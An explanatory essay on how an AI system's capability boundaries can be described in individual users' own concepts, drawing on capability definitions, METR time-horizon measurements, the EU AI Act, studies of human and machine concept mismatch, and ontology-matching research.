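# Translating an AI system's capability boundaries into each user's own vocabulary

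## What it means to state an AI system's limits in a user's own words

People who use an AI system need to know in which situations it works well and in which it works badly. Its developers usually describe these limits in the terms they used to build and test it, such as image resolution or the make-up of a test set. Users think in other terms, which depend on their work and training. Translating the limits into users' terms is a problem for AI planning (the study of programs that choose sequences of actions to reach a goal), explainable AI (the attempt to make the outputs of machine learning systems understandable to people), and research on how people form and learn concepts.

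An invented example shows most of the difficulty. A records office uses an AI system to read scanned paper forms and copy their contents into a database. The system makes mistakes when contrast is low, meaning the ink and paper have nearly the same brightness in the scan. Two people send it forms, and neither ever talks about contrast. The archivist sorts forms into "faded" and "crisp", while the clerk sorts them into "old" and "new" because the shelves are arranged that way.

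Most forms that the archivist calls faded do have low contrast, so "it misreads faded forms" would serve her fairly well, though it would not warn her about a crisp form scanned with a failing lamp. The clerk's words fit less well. Many old forms have faded, but one written in good ink and kept in a dark drawer for eighty years may scan perfectly, while one printed last week on a failing printer may not. A clerk who believes the system fails on old forms will retype many that it would have read correctly and trust it with some new ones that it garbles.

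A concept is a way of sorting situations into those that fit it and those that do not. "Faded" and "low contrast" are both concepts. A user's vocabulary is the set of concepts she can recognise and reason with, including those she has no word for. The clerk may have no term for low contrast, but she recognises the kind of page she has to carry to the window. The system holds its information in an internal representation, which in a neural network means the numbers (activations) in its layers. Those numbers may well reflect contrast, but none of them is labelled "contrast". A vocabulary mismatch is any difference between the concepts a user has and the ones that determine what the system does. The clerk has a larger mismatch with the system than the archivist does.

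The system is a black box to both of them, meaning that they can see what goes in and what comes out but can't follow what happens in between. Verma, in *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, uses the term relative to the user, because most users neither designed the systems they work with nor have the skill to understand their inner workings. One way around this is a symbolic model, which describes the system using named conditions and effects instead of numbers. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, describe a program that plays a video game based on "The Legend of Zelda". The program works from pixel-level states and produces keystrokes, but their description of it uses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about objects, such as "the player is next to the monster"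 and "the monster is alive". If those statements hold, the player can reach a state in which the monster is no longer alive. Conditions like these, which must hold for success, are called preconditions.

Each predicate needs a rule for deciding from the raw state whether it is true, and the rule may be rough. For toy blocks, Verma and colleagues count block A as "on" block B whenever A is higher than B and has the same horizontal position. Under that rule, the top block in a stack of three is "on" the bottom one, though most people wouldn't say so. A description can therefore use the same word as the user but mean something different by it.

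Finally, an explanation is any statement that should help a person understand when or why a system behaves as it does. It is faithful to the extent that it is true of the system, and understandable to the extent that it helps a user predict the system correctly. This sense of "understandable" is stricter than the everyday one, since a clear sentence that leads to wrong predictions is not very understandable. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that the opacity of deep networks has forced explainable AI to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism. Many of its explanations therefore read well but are not based on a faithful account of how the network computes. An explanation can just as easily be faithful but useless to the user, as a contrast threshold given to three decimal places would be to the clerk.

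### What counts as a capability

People use "capability" for several things that users would do well to distinguish. One is the list of elementary actions a system can take. In the Zelda game these are keystrokes, whereas defeating the monster and picking up the key are capabilities. A user can learn almost nothing from the keystrokes about what the program will achieve, because a hopeless player and an expert have the same ones. Verma and colleagues add that an update to the program's algorithms can change its capabilities without changing its actions. For the form reader, the elementary action is outputting a character, and the capability is copying a form correctly.

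In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". An output counts as an attempt at X, without assuming the model has a will, when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. Their behavioural test for this is whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes in the input, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" passes if replacing 23 with 24 changes the answer and rewording the question does not. A model instructed to always output 57 also gives the right sum, but it fails the test because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 58. For the form reader, a different surname on the form should change the output, but a slightly crooked sheet should not.

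The full definition has a further part. The conditional must hold reliably across many instances of the task, in at least one set of background conditions. By background conditions Harding and Sharadin mean the wording of the prompt, the settings by which the model picks its output, and the software around it. Each part of the definition deals with a way of going wrong:

- Reliability excludes luck. A program that picks every word at random will occasionally produce a correct answer.
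- The "if it tried" clause excludes coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has memorised these particular vases. They find the same thing in practice: the language model BERT scored well on tests of logical inference largely by shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse when researchers built examples on which the shortcuts fail.
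- The freedom to choose background conditions separates competence from performance. Someone who can spot a forgery has not lost the ability when the lights are bad.

Harding and Sharadin concede several weaknesses in the account. A behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in every case. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The account also has trouble with a model whose training has made it unable even to attempt, say, hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, though most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin point to a possible repair from the philosophy of action, which requires that something the model is likely to do would lead to success. These problems hardly affect a form reader, which attempts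 every form it receives.

Developers most often publish scores, but a score is not a capability either. Harding and Sharadin describe a benchmark as a particular set of test items plus a rule for adding up the results, and there is always some gap between what it measures and what matters where people use the system. A form reader tested mainly on clean modern scans could score very well and still be a poor choice for this records office. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats the score as a noisy aggregate of results on unlike items. It locates capability in "slices", groups of test items that share structured conditions, and looks for a stable pattern of success or failure within them. It also warns against reading much into a single failed item, since ambiguous wording or a fault in parsing the answer can cause the failure. Slices are close to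 what a user needs, but whoever designs the evaluation chooses the conditions that define them, and the user may not recognise those conditions.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Harding and Sharadin give the example of fine-tuning language models on human preferences, which makes them much less likely to attempt harmful requests but leaves most of their abilities in place. A user who is refused and concludes "it can't" has often mistaken a tendency for a limit. Prompts can affect either one. Worked examples help get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does.

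### Where the boundary runs

Write x for a situation and P(success | x) for the probability that the system does the task correctly in it. For a chosen threshold t, the situations within the system's reach are the set

{ x : P(success | x) ≥ t }

and the capability boundary is the edge of that set. This is a narrower notion than Harding and Sharadin's general ability. They ask whether any background conditions exist in which the model succeeds, and the archivist wants to know what will happen at her desk, with the conditions she has. They allow for this with what they call deployment-specific abilities. Note that refusals now count as failures, so propensity comes back in. For planning the day's work that seems right, although a refusal and a misreading call for different remedies.

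Whether a form filled in with brown ink on brownish paper, which the system reads correctly on most attempts but not all, lies inside the boundary depends first on the threshold t. A family historian who searches the database for surnames loses a minute over a wrong entry and can accept a low threshold, but an official who works out pensions from the dates of birth cannot. The boundary also depends on the prompt and the tools. Telling the system that the third box holds a date rules out some readings that had looked equally likely, and may bring the form inside even the official's boundary. A small program that increases the contrast of every scan before the system sees it may bring a whole shelf of forms inside, making the archivist's rule about faded forms false without any change to the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest the convention that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations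 belongs to the model and the rest is background. If the office never switches the contrast program off, its staff can reasonably treat it as part of the system whose limits they are learning.

Real measurements show the same dependence. The evaluation organisation METR tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts success from task length, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The 80% threshold gives the shorter length. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small development set and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, so the result describes the model and scaffold together. METR does not report a 99% figure, which a cautious user would most like to know. That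 figure would be the hardest to measure, because it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

METR also reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Any user understands task length, and on average it predicts success. But for most tasks in that range, something other than length determines whether the agent succeeds, so a user who knows only the length can't tell which ones it will complete. The boundary of the agent's abilities may be fairly sharp when described in terms other than length.

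Still, some of the blur in a capability boundary is real. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds where the definition above has one. Tasks with a success probability of practically zero are out of reach, tasks above a chosen probability are reliably solvable, and tasks in between have high variance. It is accurate to tell a user that the system can "sometimes" do the tasks in this middle band, however good her vocabulary.

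A model can contain information about its capability boundary in a form that users can't read. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that reasoning models' activations at the end of a mathematics question, before any reasoning had begun, partly predicted whether the model would eventually get the answer right. Among the questions the models solved, those nearer the boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as much text to work through. The paper acknowledges that the signal may partly reflect how hard the question is in general, and the result comes from one evaluation setup. Even without these caveats, the signal provides only a numerical forecast, with no condition that anyone could put into words.

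Capability boundaries also change over time, so an accurate description may be wrong within months. METR published its GPT-5 figure in August 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Who has to be able to read it

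People who misjudge an AI system's boundary may rely on it where it fails or leave it unused where it works. Verma and colleagues mention unproductive use and, at worst, serious accidents as consequences. They also observe that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often do not know which questions would reveal its limits. Over-reliance can develop without anyone deciding to extend the system's use. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on how managers delegate to AI, describes how permission for a bounded use "silently becomes authority for a broader one", as when people start to treat a summarising tool as an independent check on the facts. They have no statement of the boundary that they could use to check whether they had crossed it.

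The EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to risk, will soon require such statements for high-risk systems. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these systems must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers, the people or organisations that use a system in their work. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations of performance, including its accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Low contrast would be such a circumstance, although a plain form reader would probably not count as high-risk.

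The duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason.

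It is unclear how far the duty extends to individual users. Under Recital 72 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should take account of the "needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers" and, where appropriate, give examples of limitations. Target deployers are a class of customer, and in the invented case the deployer is the records office. One set of instructions could therefore satisfy the law and suit the archivist but still leave the clerk retyping the wrong forms. Verma's research programme is aimed more closely at individual users, with an assessment tool that takes in one user's preferred vocabulary and uses it to describe the system's capabilities.

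The question for what follows is whether, in general, a description of a system's limits can be in a particular user's words, true of the system, and usable by her. "It misreads old forms" is in the clerk's words but is untrue of many forms. A contrast figure is true, but she cannot apply it. "It misreads any page you would have to carry to the window" might meet all three conditions, but somebody would have to come up with that sentence and check whether the pages the clerk would carry to the window are the ones the system gets wrong.

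## How users' concepts differ from one another's and from a model's

A sentence about the form reader may help the archivist but not the clerk. The clerk may have no concept that fits the system's errors, or she may apply the right word to the wrong pages. These problems need different remedies, so we should separate them before asking how common they are.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Sometimes the user lacks a concept that the system's behaviour depends on. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, and went on to win the game. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the move reflected some general pattern on the board that people had not thought of. When they wrote, nobody had worked out what that pattern was.

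A user can also have a concept that the model lacks. This can be hard to spot, because a method for labelling the network's units may assign them the concept anyway. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) studied a network trained to tell bird species apart. They applied an existing labelling method to it, using general pictures in which people had marked the objects, and the method labelled some units "pool table" and "car". Neither object appears in the bird data, and La Rosa and Gilpin treat the labels as artefacts.

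A user and a model may also share a word but apply it to different cases. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later called the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because it probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment. The same problem occurs in office software when a user asks for a "clearer" paragraph. As *Alignment Games* (2026) points out, the system usually doesn't state how it interprets "clearer".

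A few test questions may not reveal that a model's concept differs from a person's. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such questions work for people because human misunderstandings are few and structured. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model that misunderstands haiku in a way no person would could pass the test and still make mistakes on other questions about haiku.

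Either the user or the model may draw finer distinctions than the other. When labels came from a fixed list of everyday objects, the bird network's units tended to get ones such as "bird" or "animal", which are accurate but almost useless for a network that is shown only birds. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate how many of the concepts in each label were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Labels from the everyday list averaged 2.59, and those from a list made for the task, with species, colours and body parts, averaged 4.30. In the records office, the form reader might draw the finer distinctions, if it does well on ballpoint and badly on pencil while the clerk calls both "handwriting".

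Lastly, the user's list of concepts can be incomplete without anyone knowing. Suppose the records office has staff report errors from a menu that offers "faded", "torn" and "stained". None of these describes a form scanned inside a shiny plastic sleeve, so staff choose "stained". After a year, the office's statistics on stains include errors that the sleeves caused. This mismatch is the hardest to find, since comparing the office's list with the system's behaviour item by item will always produce a best match, even when the right concept is missing from the list.

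### How much people differ from one another

People choose different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously use for things they might want from a computer, in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

In the group's text-editing study, 48 secretarial and high-school students looked at marked-up text and wrote instructions telling another typist what to change. Two students used the same main verb for the same correction only 8% of the time. A single student who met the same kind of correction twice used the same verb 34% of the time. When expert and novice cooks chose index words for recipes, the experts' words guided other people no better than the novices' did.

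In simulations, Furnas and colleagues found that a system which responds only to its designer's favourite word will fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. They proposed "unlimited aliasing", which lets each thing have as many names as people use for it. This works because the disagreement is about words. A typist who writes "omit" and one who writes "remove" have the same correction in mind, so a list of synonyms is enough to link both words to it.

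Synonyms do not help when two people use the same word for different concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person got 36 questions about a single target, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", and every question came up twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Yet two people picked at random agreed only about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

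A statistical model then grouped the respondents, adding a group only where their answers differed by more than individual inconsistency could explain. With up to 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 variants for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. An estimator that ecologists use to account for unseen species put the number in the wider population as high as 50. The chance that two randomly chosen people share a variant ranged from 14 to 70% for animals and from 13 to 33% for politicians.

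In a second experiment, 1,000 other people said whether various adjectives applied, and the counts were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether they are graceful.

The respondents were mostly unaware of these differences. For each question, Marti and colleagues asked them how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They guessed about two thirds almost regardless of the true number, even when almost nobody agreed with them. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was very high.

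It is less clear how much this variation matters for a statement of limits. Someone who finds a finch more like a whale than a penguin may still agree with everyone else about which birds are finches, and a statement like "it misreads faded forms" depends on which forms the user counts as faded. Marti and colleagues cite older work by Labov, who found that people disagree about what counts as a cup or a bowl mainly in atypical cases. This is only partly reassuring, because systems can fail on atypical cases too. Marti and colleagues' own study also probably undercounts the variants of each concept, because it asked few, fairly coarse questions of a rather homogeneous group.

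A single vocabulary shared by all users looks hard to defend, but there are easier alternatives to writing a separate one for each person. Since the respondents fell into groups, a few versions of a description might serve most of an office. A developer could also choose concepts on which nearly everyone agrees, like "slippery" rather than "graceful", and write "a crease runs through the text" instead of "the form is in poor condition". Giving the clerk twenty forms to sort would show what she means by "faded" better than asking whether she knows the word, because she will say yes and assume that others mean the same.

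### Human concepts and machine concepts

In 2022 Been Kim drew human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M, and Hewitt and colleagues build on her picture. Whatever lay behind AlphaGo's move would be in the part of M outside H, while the part of H outside M contains concepts that only people have. An explanation in existing words can use only concepts in the overlap.

The picture is useful, but it simplifies in two ways. First, Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts that seem to lie in the overlap will, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. Taken strictly, that would leave the overlap nearly empty, so the practical question becomes whether two concepts agree on the cases that matter to the user. Second, if Marti and colleagues are right, there are many sets H rather than one, and the clerk's may lack a concept that the archivist's contains.

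In practice, researchers search an even smaller set, the part of H that somebody has written down. La Rosa and Gilpin give an example from a network trained to recognise kinds of places. Their method looks for the combination of listed concepts whose position in the pictures best matches the area where a unit is active. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union, so 1 is a perfect match. To a person looking at the pictures, one unit appeared to respond to shops or shop windows. The list contained neither term, so the method labelled the unit "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with a score of 0.093.

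The label is understandable, because shop fronts tend to have names on them, but anyone relying on it would expect the unit to respond to a logo on a lorry. Its score of 0.093 also looked ordinary, since the method's average scores in the three highest ranges of activation were between 0.079 and 0.130. Someone therefore had to look at the pictures to notice that a term was missing. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms, the search used them and the score rose. A bad suggestion would have done little harm, because the search discards terms that fit worse than the ones it has.

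### Does the gap close as models improve?

Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that waiting for larger models will solve the problem. Within a few years language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and working code, so the shared region has grown, and on this view it will keep growing with larger models until nothing is left outside it. One possible reason is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, because they approach a common statistical model of reality. If human concepts reflect the same reality, models' concepts should end up close to people's as well.

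Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap narrowed while machines were catching up with people, and will probably widen again if machines overtake them. They also mention prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes the response, an effect nobody yet knows how to reason about.

The reply seems hasty in one respect, because better performance can come from speed or memory alone. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without using any concept its owner lacks. The chess program AlphaZero supports the reply better, since researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to grandmasters. But they then taught them to four of the world's best players, so people could close this gap in concepts.

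Much of the measurement compares models with other models. Researchers feed the same items to two networks and check whether both arrange them alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For one family of measures, chance similarity grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and n is the number of items, so wider networks look more alike. Many studies also report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which gives them more chances of a high score.

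To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that any remaining similarity was accidental, and used that similarity as the zero point. Most of the reported convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near each other, but not in how near they were. For a measure that compares each item's k nearest neighbours in a set of n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1), regardless of the network's size.

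*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between pairs of language models was far lower for close neighbours (about 0.10, with neighbourhoods of 0.5% of the sentences) than for the overall arrangement (about 0.53). This result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, despite appearing to be the opposite, because it compares close and distant relations within one pair of models, while they asked which kind of similarity grows as models improve. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of the dispute to such differences in criteria. In their analysis, the Platonic hypothesis requires a much stronger form of agreement than the neighbour overlap that researchers offer as evidence for it.

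However, two models could agree with each other and still both have concepts very different from a user's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list what comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice", a task psychologists had given to people. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association, then correlated the models' profiles with people's across 293 words. The best model reached about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better. The models' answers included more word associations and fewer mentions of feelings than people's did, and resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

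Chlapanis and colleagues got a different result when they named the dimensions and asked the models to rate words on them. The gap between the models and human raters shrank to about 0.1, and larger models did do better. So a model can apply a human concept well when someone names it but make little use of it otherwise. This complicates translating a system's limits into a user's words, because a fluent description in those words is weak evidence that the system's behavior depends on the concepts they express.

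Other comparisons with people are also mixed. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found more human-like representations in larger models, models with more training data, and models trained to follow instructions. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also found larger models closer to people, but unevenly. Size seemed to help more with aspects of meaning that show up in text, such as time and perception, than with emotion, agency, social inference and the causes of events. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment on similarity to brain activity that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

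There is little direct evidence on whether superhuman models diverge from people. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people across 258 experiments, 11 of which had reported accuracy. In those 11, Gemini's answers were closer to people's average answers when its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (r = 0.72, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.93). This is only weak evidence against a widening gap, because the experiments were chosen as ones where people are already close to optimal, leaving a model hardly any room to be superhuman. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation, across six vision models, between a model's performance and how interpretable people find it.

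Bigger models' concepts seem to get closer to people's on some dimensions, mostly those that text records well. None of these measurements justifies assuming that the trend will continue until the gap closes. The evidence for a widening gap still comes mainly from board games.

### Are the valuable capabilities the ones no rule can capture?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the gap between users' concepts and a model's cannot close for the model's most valuable capabilities. If a set of human-readable rules could fully describe a language model's behaviour on every input, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from if-then rules supplied by specialists. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of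 rules exists, and that the value of language models lies in the capabilities that rules cannot capture.

Cheng's explanation is "representation mismatch". Human tools such as language and logic are discrete, while the quantities inside a model vary continuously and all depend on one another. Cheng's analogy is Cook Ding, the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, which all affect one another.

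The failure of expert systems does not show that adequate rules are impossible to write. Those systems failed with the rules that people managed to write at the time, which is little evidence about all the rules that could be written. A language model on a computer is already a finite set of exact instructions. Nobody can read them usefully, so Cheng's claim depends on how long a "human-readable" set of rules may be, which Cheng does not say. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe Cook Ding's skill, but then argues that the obstacle is one of principle.

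The conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. If no set of rules covers everything a model does, the part left out need not be the valuable part. Adding two numbers correctly is valuable, and the rules for it fit on a page. Continuity does not rule out useful descriptions either, since "it fails below this contrast" is a discrete rule about a continuous quantity. A user's vocabulary includes concepts that people can recognize without being able to define. Cheng observes, for example, that people who cannot define the shape of a watermelon can still see that it is more like a cantaloupe than a banana.

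Cheng also cites a more modest theorem, that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This does apply to a sentence written for the clerk, because the sentence will always be far simpler than the system. As Cheng states it, the theorem does not establish how many inputs the sentence will be wrong about, or whether the clerk will ever come across them.

A user needs to know when the system succeeds, not how it works. Cook Ding's employer could know that he is superb with oxen and hopeless with fish without understanding his technique. The limits of a capability can be much simpler than the workings behind it. They can also be irregular, as METR's mixed results on tasks of similar length suggest, and then there may be no short, true way to describe them in anyone's vocabulary.

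## Matching two sets of concepts

When organisations merge their databases, each often has its own list of categories, and somebody has to work out which entries correspond. An ontology is an explicit list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Finding the correspondences between two ontologies is called ontology alignment, or ontology matching. Researchers have compared programs for this since 2004, and their results give a good idea of how well matching works when both sides have written their concepts down.

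### A small alignment by hand

An alignment is a set of correspondences. In the usual notation, which Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) set out in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, each correspondence has four parts:

⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩

Here e₁ and e₂ are entities, one from each ontology, r is the relation between them, and c is a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. The relation is typically "equal", "broader" or "narrower". Some researchers add "overlap" and "disjoint" (no case falls under both concepts).

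Suppose the supplier of the form reader publishes the page types it used in testing, and the records office wants to match them with the clerk's categories. The result might look like this, with each relation read from left to right:

| Clerk's concept | Supplier's concept | Relation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| typed form | machine-printed form | equal | 0.95 |
| torn form | damaged form | narrower | 0.9 |
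| handwritten form | form in pencil | broader | 0.95 |
| typed form | form in pencil | disjoint | 0.95 |
| new form | reprint | broader | 0.8 |
| old form | old form | overlap | 0.7 |

The two concepts in the last pair differ, even though they share a name. The clerk calls a form old if it belongs on the old shelves, while the supplier calls it old if a newer layout has replaced it. A reprint, meaning a fresh copy of a replaced layout, is therefore old to the supplier and new to the clerk. A form whose layout has not changed in forty years may be old only to the clerk. If the office matched the two concepts by name, the clerk would apply the supplier's test results for "old forms" to the wrong shelves.

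The same thing happens in real data. *Crowd-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2026) gives the example of "NCI", which usually means the National Cancer Institute but in Australian research more often means the National Computational Infrastructure.

The confidence applies to the whole claim. The 0.7 in the last row means that "overlap" is probably the right relation. It does not measure how many forms the two concepts share.

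### How matchers find correspondences

The textbook *Ontology Matching*, by Jérôme Euzenat and Pavel Shvaiko, distinguishes syntactic, external and semantic kinds of similarity. In practice, matching programs use names, structure, shared instances and logic.

Most matchers begin with names. They compare spellings, look up synonyms, or use a language model to turn each label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings get similar numbers. Names alone can be enough to find many of the correct pairs. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest full set of scores from the initiative's yearly comparison of matchers. For mouse and human anatomy, 99.7% of the pairs proposed by a baseline that accepts only identical names were correct, and it found 62% of all the correct pairs. For ontologies about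 organising conferences, the figures were 76% and 41%. Anatomists have probably standardised their terms more than conference organisers have.

The structure of two lists can help match their concepts when the names are misleading. Lushnei and colleagues cite a "locality principle" that matching entities should have similar surroundings. Reprints are under "old form" in the supplier's list and "new form" in the clerk's, which suggests that "old" means something different in each.

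Shared instances are cases that both sides have sorted. Suppose the clerk and the supplier each sort the same 100 forms. The clerk calls 40 of them old, the supplier calls 35 old, and 20 are in both groups. The overlap divided by the union is only 20/55, or 0.36. If all 10 torn forms are among the 25 damaged ones, "torn" is probably narrower than "damaged". Counting cases can therefore show how two concepts are related without comparing their names. The result depends on the sample, because in a box with no reprints both meanings of "old" might cover exactly the same forms.

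Finally, a program called a reasoner can check whether the correspondences contradict each other. Suppose a matcher has proposed that the supplier's "old form" and the clerk's "old form" are equal. In the supplier's list, every reprint is an old form. In the alignment, every reprint is a new form in the clerk's sense, and in the clerk's list, no form is both old and new. Together, these statements imply that reprints cannot exist, so at least one must be wrong, though the check does not identify which.

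Passing the check doesn't prove that a match is correct either. LogMap, a matcher that uses logical reasoning, produced no consistency violations on the 2025 conference ontologies, while another matcher, Matcha, produced 115. But about a quarter of LogMap's matches were still wrong.

### How well matching works

Evaluators compare the alignment A that a program produces with a reference alignment R, which experts have usually prepared:

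precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, recall is the share of correct matches that the program found, and F combines the two. If a program returned the first three rows of the table above and wrongly added that "old form" equals "old form", it would have a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/6 and an F of 0.6.

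Twenty systems took part in the OAEI's 2025 campaign. Matcha had the highest F-measure on anatomy, at 0.94. Agent-OM, a matcher built on language models, scored 0.92 in its first year (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*). On the conference ontologies, the best system scored 0.65, while matching only identical names scored 0.53. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues write that existing methods have reached a plateau.

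These scores mostly measure how well systems find equal concepts. In 2025 the OAEI added a track for the other relations, and the best average F over its ten datasets was 0.19. On industrial product catalogues, every system averaged below 0.10. One pair of catalogues has 255 equal pairs and 17,738 overlapping ones, so a program that looks mainly for equal pairs will miss nearly all the matches. The OAEI kept the track in its programme, citing growing demand for matching where equality is not enough (OAEI, 2026).

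In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to that of a user who lacks a concept. For each concept, their program retrieves the five most similar concepts in the target ontology. A language model then decides whether any of them is equal to the original. If none is, it looks for the closest broader concept, moving up the hierarchy by at most two levels. To create test cases with no equal, Song and colleagues deleted the equal concept from the target ontology and counted its direct parent as the right answer.

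When an equal concept existed, the program found it in 75 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. It found the right broader concept in only 17 to 51%. The second range somewhat understates the program's ability, since an answer one level too broad would be true but count as an error. The main experiments also used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. Even so, the gap is large, and the weaker results are in the cases that matter most here, because when the clerk has no equal for a concept, the useful answer is the closest concept she does have.

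### When someone checks the matches

Because automatic matching still makes errors, many systems pass doubtful matches to a person. Lushnei and colleagues tried a language model in that role. LogMap selected the pairs it could not resolve, and the model answered questions such as whether "alveolus epithelium", a kind of lung epithelium, means the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", a kind of epithelium. The best combination of model and prompt accepted 82% of the correct pairs and rejected 73% of the wrong ones on average. This was much better than LogMap's own decisions on these pairs, but F over the whole task rose only from 0.737 to 0.749. The model did about as well as a simulated expert who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

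The OAEI's interactive track also simulates its users, with error rates from 0 to 30%. On the conference ontologies, the matcher ALIN had an F-measure of 0.67 with no user, 0.79 with a perfect user, and 0.57 with a user who was wrong 30% of the time. LogMap had the user check fewer than half as many pairs, and its scores varied less, at 0.69, 0.72 and 0.68. An error-prone user can therefore produce worse results than no user, especially when the program relies heavily on the user's answers.

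Qiang and colleagues propose using crowds in *Crowd-OM*. Their system mixes in questions with known answers and gives each person a trustworthiness score τ, the share of those questions she got right. For a disputed pair q it computes

w(q) = (1/N) Σ d(u, q) τ(u)

where N is the number of people and d(u, q) is 1 if person u says "equivalent" and 0 otherwise. By default, the pair counts as equivalent if the score is above 0.5. The system also fills in answers that follow logically from earlier ones. In tests with 100 simulated annotators, the weighting helped when experts made up between 10 and 60% of the group.

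It is hard to know how far these simulations apply to real people. The simulated users make mistakes at random, and a majority vote removes random mistakes quite well, but real mistakes often have a common cause. Ten clerks who all shelve forms by age would probably all accept "old form" as equal to "old form", and a vote among them wouldn't reveal the problem. The clerks probably wouldn't notice it either, since Marti and colleagues found that people overestimate how many others share their concepts.

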